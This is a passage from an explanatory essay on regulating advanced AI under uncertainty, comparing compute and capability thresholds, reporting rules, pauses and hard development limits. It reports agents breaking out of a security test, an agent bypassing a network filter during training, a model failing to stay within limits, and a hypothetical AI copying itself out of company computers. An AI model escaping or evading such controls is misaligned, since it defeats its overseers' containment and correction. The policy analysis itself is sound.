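Casper and colleagues add that industries have often called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". (This is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the request is wrong.)

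Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The proposal lists 15 process measures for AI. For instance, developers would have to register their most advanced systems with the government, let outsiders assess the risks, and report serious incidents. The law would also protect employees who reported violations.

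They argue that ignorance about AI is a reason to adopt process rules now. Suppose a government applies a rule to every AI system that took more than a certain amount of computing power to build. Computing power is a poor guide to danger, so the rule will catch some harmless systems. That mistake could do a lot of harm if the rule is a ban, but if the rule only requires registration, some companies will fill in forms unnecessarily. A rule that does little harm when it is wrong has a low break-even probability, so the government doesn't need a very accurate estimate of the risk to justify it.

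The distinction is less clear in practice. A process rule can work like a temporary ban if it makes a company wait for an outside assessment before releasing a system. The paperwork may also be much harder for a small company to afford than for a large one. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are generally far less burdensome than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised to do some of this work voluntarily.

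A more serious limitation is that evidence doesn't protect anyone until somebody acts on it. A regulator could receive excellent reports of a growing danger but have no power to respond. If the shortest forecasts are right, there may be little time to collect the evidence, agree on what it means and pass a substantive rule.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

Even an accurate forecast wouldn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor. If a forecaster with a perfect record refused to explain her reasoning, a government that restricted people based on her forecasts would still owe them a better reason. A government can also have good grounds for using an inaccurate model. Congress relies on budget scores because both parties accept the procedure that produces them, even though the scores may be far from the truth. Improving the models is therefore a separate task from justifying a policy to the people it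 affects.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's principle seems too strong if it means that a state may never restrict people because of a disputed belief. Reasonable people disagreed about Covid lockdowns and about how safe nuclear plants needed to be, and governments still had to decide. Not regulating can also impose risks on people without their agreement. If a company builds a dangerous AI system, its neighbours share the risk whether or not they accept the company's view of it.

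Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they discuss why forecasters might overestimate the risk and deliberately leave out why forecasters might underestimate it. This may be a fair rule for deciding when a government can use force, but it is a bad way to estimate a risk because it accounts for errors in only one direction.

A weaker version of their principle is easier to defend. The more a policy takes from people, the better the government's reasons should be. Narayanan and Kapoor accept something close to this, since they say forecasts used for lower-stakes policies don't have to satisfy every reasonable person. On this view, a legislature could require companies to report incidents because of a danger it can't measure, but would need much better evidence to forbid them to build a system.

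### What each side concedes

Narayanan and Kapoor support policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, and they want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They also see a use for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check. They say even forecasts of extinction may help companies and other private decision-makers.

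Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. Lifland mostly agreed with titotal that people shouldn't take actions that would backfire if advanced AI took a long time to arrive. The forum essay allows that, for governments, a false alarm might be worse than a missed warning. Thorstad grants that the argument from a small probability might succeed once, depending on the numbers, but not if its defenders repeat it for every doubtful step.

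These concessions narrow the disagreement to whether to impose expensive restrictions on AI before there is clear evidence of a catastrophic danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject such restrictions, because they want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who told them that uncertainty cuts both ways asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. That is a fair question, because a measure that costs almost nothing can easily be worthwhile if the risk is negligible and still be far too weak if the risk is high.

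## Which AI rules still work if the models behind them are wrong?

Governments and companies have adopted rules for advanced AI, each based on some model of the danger. A rule based on a wrong model can still work if its mistakes do little harm, people notice them quickly, and the rule is easy to change. Few AI rules meet all three conditions. Some would do little harm if people have exaggerated the danger, but would also offer little protection if it is real.

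### Thresholds of computing power

Laws in the EU, California and New York single out AI systems by the number of calculations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose system poses a "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, both use 10²⁶. Legislators know that the number is only a proxy for danger, but a company can work it out before anyone has tested the system.

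The proxy misses some capable systems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the best American systems on some tests. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier system that had about 37 billion active parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text. By a standard rule of thumb, multiplying those two numbers together and then by six estimates the calculations used to train the earlier system. The result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU's figure.

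Systems can also improve by computing for longer when they answer a question. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, which works this way, solved over 25% of the problems in a hard mathematics test on which earlier systems had managed 2%. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete.

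Regulating a harmless system is a fairly minor mistake, because the main duties are to assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents. In the EU, a company can also argue that its system isn't dangerous despite its size. Missing a dangerous system could be far worse. The European Commission can bring smaller systems under the rules one at a time, but it first has to find out about them. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a small company could build a very capable system and avoid them.

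Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing power used to train AI systems grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, the largest systems would pass a threshold set at ten times their training compute in about a year and a half. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. California's legislature has to pass a law to change its threshold, although a state agency will recommend changes every year. An adaptive plan also has to specify what information should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues point out that the main AI frameworks don't do this, although they provide ways to change the rules.

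### Thresholds of ability

A capability threshold is closer to the danger because it depends on what a system can do. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare it with a threshold for the risk itself, such as a company's promise that its system won't raise the chance of a very costly cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points. They think a risk threshold is better in principle, but that nobody can yet estimate such chances reliably. For now, they want companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on capability tests.

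Someone still has to guess how much harm a given ability would do. But a company can make that guess long before a launch, when nobody knows which product the threshold will delay.

Tests can't always show whether a system has crossed a risk threshold, and OpenAI has sometimes assumed that one has. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming system, as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In August it said it couldn't rule out that a more advanced system, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the next level, "Critical". On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Assuming that a system has crossed the threshold makes sense when the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm they prevent, because the safeguards are then worthwhile even if the probability that it has crossed is low.

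Overestimating a model's danger is easier to notice than underestimating it. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. If OpenAI has overestimated the danger, people who defend computer networks lose a useful tool and can complain. But if a test misses a dangerous ability, nobody may find out until someone uses it. A company that learns mainly from complaints will therefore tend to loosen its thresholds.

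Companies can also change what happens when a system crosses a threshold. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) still describes the leading companies' policies as containing firm commitments to halt, which shows how quickly such descriptions go out of date.

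Mengesha also cites experiments that help explain why a company might abandon such a pledge. Groups of players could prevent a simulated climate disaster if together they contributed enough money. When they weren't sure how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though the players wanted to prevent the disaster. AI companies don't know what level of ability is dangerous either, and each has reason to doubt that the others will stop.

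### Margins for error

Companies that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to estimate the probability and severity of serious harms, in numbers or in words, and then to leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal what a system can do, and safeguards that people get round.

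The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Suppose a company reassesses its best system every six months. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow 1.8-fold between assessments, and if they double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold. A threefold margin covers both. But METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of about 25, depending on how METR scored cheating, and a threefold margin wouldn't cover an error of that size.

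The EU could check margins for abilities against results, as bank supervisors do, because a company can predict how its next system will score and compare the prediction with the outcome. The code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as a factor to consider. But there are no outcomes to count for the probability of a catastrophe, so a regulator could not easily tell a generous margin from a useless one.

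### Reports, outside evaluators and audits

A regulator needs information to correct any of these thresholds or margins. California gives companies 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger, and New York will give them 72 hours. In many cases, the EU code also asks companies to have independent evaluators test their most advanced systems. If the danger turns out to be small, these rules will mainly have taken up staff time and exposed some trade secrets.

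The information may still be misleading. Companies can report only what they notice, and more reports may mean better monitoring rather than more danger. Xavier notes that scams, blackmail and other harms are already happening, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity are limited. Evaluators can find an ability that the company missed, but not finding an ability doesn't prove that the AI lacks it.

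Illinois will require audits from 2028. Auditors can more easily check whether a company follows its own safety plan than whether the plan is good enough. Whether 2028 is soon enough also depends on a model of AI progress. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the audits will start after they would have been most useful. If progress is slower, companies and auditors will have time to work out how to do them.

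### Pauses and staged releases

After its agents broke out of a security test in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. Six months earlier, the company had withdrawn its pledge to pause, but it still paused when it saw a reason to.

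In September an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training. OpenAI then said it would stop other training, testing and use of its most capable systems wherever they could use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

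So most of these pauses followed incidents, and only the shelved release resulted from tests. None resulted from a forecast of when AI would become dangerous. Reacting to incidents works well if small failures come before large ones, but it can't protect anyone from a danger whose first visible failure is a catastrophe.

A short pause does little harm and is easy to end. If time horizons double every four months, a company that loses two weeks has systems with time horizons about 8% shorter than they would otherwise have been. The harm is greater if competitors use the time to overtake it, and the company could also easily end the pause too soon.

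Staged release limits the damage in a similar way. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and kept its full cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. If they had found a serious fault, OpenAI could have withdrawn access from these few users, which it could not have done if it had published the system for anyone to download.

### Free experiments up to a hard limit

Companies usually know more about their systems than regulators do. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study what a regulator should do in that position. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and developing it further makes a beneficial technology better and a harmful one worse. Development is irreversible, and the developer learns privately as it goes. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn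 anything, so she looks for the rule whose worst possible outcome is best.

In the 2024 version, that rule is a fixed entry fee followed by free development up to a hard limit. In a November 2025 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo drop the fee, which is useful only for raising revenue, and let the limit change as the regulator learns.

A simplified example shows why this works. Suppose each step of development benefits society by 1 if the technology is safe, but does more harm than the one before if it is dangerous. The developer receives the full benefit and bears only a third of the harm. The table leaves out the value of anything learned from a step.

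| Step | Harm to society if dangerous | Society gains on average if the chance of danger is below | The developer gains on average if it is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 9 | 10% | 25% |
| 4 | 27 | 3.6% | 10% |

Suppose the regulator puts the chance of danger at 20%. She would take the first two steps herself and refuse the third, so she sets the limit after step two. Before that point, she can let the developer decide whether to continue. A developer that refuses step two must put the chance of danger at 50% or more, and society should then want it to stop too.

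Now suppose the developer sees no disaster in the first two steps and lowers its estimate to 15%. It wants to take step three, but that step is good for society only if the chance is below 10%. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". The developer has reason to be more confident, but not enough to justify the risk to everyone else. They think weak optimism arises naturally when the harm would be a rare disaster, because each month without one is slightly reassuring.

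The limit also stops a developer who has learned that the chance of danger is only 2%, which is a real loss. But the regulator can't rely on the developer's word, because a developer who believed the chance was 15% would also claim it was 2%.

A regulator can set a hard limit without knowing what share of the harm a developer would bear. The right tax, which economists often prefer to a limit, depends on that share. In the example, a tax of 0.6 on step three would deter exactly the right developers if each of them bore a third of the harm. If a developer bears only a ninth, the same tax lets it go ahead at any chance of danger below 20%. If it bears two-thirds, it stops at a chance of about 6%, when society would want it to continue.

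Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a tax can fail badly even if she knows both sides' preferences. Suppose that at development level l, people's consumption is e^(al) if the technology is safe and e^(−bl) if it is dangerous. Let γ_P and γ_A measure how strongly society and the developer dislike risk. Under a tax proportional to l, the worst possible loss to society grows without limit as the technology advances if

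(γ_P − 1) ÷ (γ_A − 1) > 1 + a ÷ b

If a equals b and γ_P is 2, the worst loss grows without limit whenever γ_A is below 1.5. For example, it grows exponentially when γ_A is 1.4 but levels off when γ_A is 1.6. Assuming a minimum level of consumption would remove the unlimited loss, as it does in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

In the work so far, the developer learns only by developing. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting, since some side effects appear only with time. The best rule then is a ceiling on the level of development at each date, which may rise as time passes and the regulator learns more. A developer that has fallen behind can catch up to the ceiling but not go past it. The rule also works if waiting gives people time to make a dangerous technology safe.

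Kolt and colleagues give another reason to start with a low ceiling. They argue that the case for strong action can weaken with time because late action may no longer contain the harm, as with border closures in a pandemic.

Among rules with the best worst case, this ceiling is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A developer can't get a looser rule by pretending to give up early, because the regulator would take its stopping as a sign that the technology is dangerous. Anthropic, by contrast, came under pressure to drop its pledge once it seemed that competitors might not stop.

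These results depend on strong assumptions:

- The regulator and the developer start with the same estimate of the danger.
- The developer always wants at least as much development as the regulator does.
- The regulator can measure the level of development and enforce the limit.

For AI, the last assumption is the hardest to meet. The level would have to be something like computing power, ability or number of users, and each is difficult to measure or only loosely related to danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave international coordination for later work, so they don't explain what to do about a rival country that ignores the limit.

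More importantly for a regulator with a bad model, their theorem concerns the form of the rule and, as they acknowledge, not where to set the limit. The rule protects her against what the developer might learn, but not against an error in her own starting estimate. If her 20% should have been 2%, she stops a useful technology too early, and if it should have been 60%, even the first step was a mistake.

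Drug trials come close to meeting the assumptions. A company can abandon a trial at any time, and the US Food and Drug Administration decides at the end of each phase whether the company may test the drug on more people. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that trials are a reliable way to learn about drugs. A regulator of AI may not learn much by default, so she may have to pay for research or require evidence before she can move the limit sensibly.

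### Robust decision making applied to AI

The US government tested each plan for the Colorado River in 1,200 possible futures. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of AI rules, although several researchers have recommended one or used parts of the method.

Mengesha recommends robust decision making for company safety policies but runs no simulations. He describes cases that current policies have no clear plan for, such as an AI system that copies itself out of a company's computers but can't improve itself. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for such cases. An independent panel would choose the cases, and the registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Some companies might post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the condition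 in their own plan was met.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) of RAND uses four hypothetical futures between radical abundance and human extinction, and argues that a country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could overtake one that moved first. Suppose the first country gains 100 a year from AI but suffers 60 a year in damage, while a second country starts two years later, gains the same 100 and suffers only 30. The second country's total net gain overtakes the first's less than five years after the first country started.

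Jackson's futures all assume that AI brings large benefits and differ only in the kind and size of the risks, so they can't show whether his advice would still work if the benefits were disappointing. He also doesn't search for the conditions under which resilience fails, as robust decision making would.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), consider a race between countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. They don't propose slowing AI down. Like robust decision making, their strategy is meant not to depend on one forecast, but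 they argue for it without testing it.

The most detailed plan for a test is a 2026 proposal for an exploratory modelling project. The project would simulate tens of thousands of futures, including a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips, so that policy institutes could see where their plans fail. It has produced no results. Its main weakness is that institutes using the same simulation might all overlook the same danger.

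Such a simulation would be much less reliable than the Colorado one. Hydrologists know how water moves through a reservoir, but nobody has a comparable account of how a reporting rule changes the chance of a catastrophe, so many of the simulated failures would reflect the programmer's assumptions. The simulation could still help identify the conditions under which a rule fails. Suppose a company takes 15 days to report an incident, a regulator takes six months to investigate, and a legislature takes a year to pass a new rule. The reporting rule then fails if the danger grows from a first warning to a catastrophe in less than about 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double four or five times in that period. A government could shorten the delay by giving the regulator emergency powers in advance, without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

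### Gaming, capture and broken promises

Companies can stay below a computing power threshold without making their systems safer. For example, they can train a small system on the answers of a large one, and the small system may gain many of the same abilities with far less computing power. Thresholds based on capabilities are harder to avoid this way, but a company can test less thoroughly when it expects an unwelcome result. Outside evaluators reduce this problem if they can choose their own tests.

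Process rules also cost money, and the burden is heaviest for small companies. If paperwork costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million. California's exemption for smaller companies addresses this, but it could also exempt a small company with a dangerous system.

Regulators may also come to depend on the companies for expertise and end up protecting them. Mengesha would rotate the members of the registry's panel to make this less likely. He also expects companies to resist precise triggers, because vague ones leave them more room to bargain. Triggers set at the wrong level can cause repeated false alarms, which lead to pressure for weaker standards.

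Companies can withdraw voluntary promises, as Anthropic did, and governments can withdraw rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. Kolt and colleagues note that President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A law passed by a legislature is harder to repeal when political opinion changes, whether the rule is good or bad.

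### Measures that both sides accept

People who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can most easily agree on measures that also help with ordinary problems. Casper and colleagues recommend incident reports. These would help regulators deal with fraud and faulty products, so they should also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test that a measure be useful even if the risk of extinction is negligible.

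Both sides also recommend resilience, *AI as Normal Technology* for a world of slow change and Jackson for one in which AI accidents are common. Preparations such as back-up systems for hospitals and power grids would help if either is right, and also in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. But for risks of extinction, Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves priority, since recovery would be impossible.

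Both should also accept plans filed in advance, at least while the plans only require companies and agencies to explain what they would do. Such plans would help governments respond faster to new evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, because governments would already have decided which findings matter.

The two sides stop agreeing when a rule would prevent a company from building something. But Narayanan and Kapoor might find it easier to accept a ceiling that took effect only after specific findings, such as repeated escapes from well-built test environments. The two sides would still have to agree beforehand on what those findings are and who outside the company would check them.
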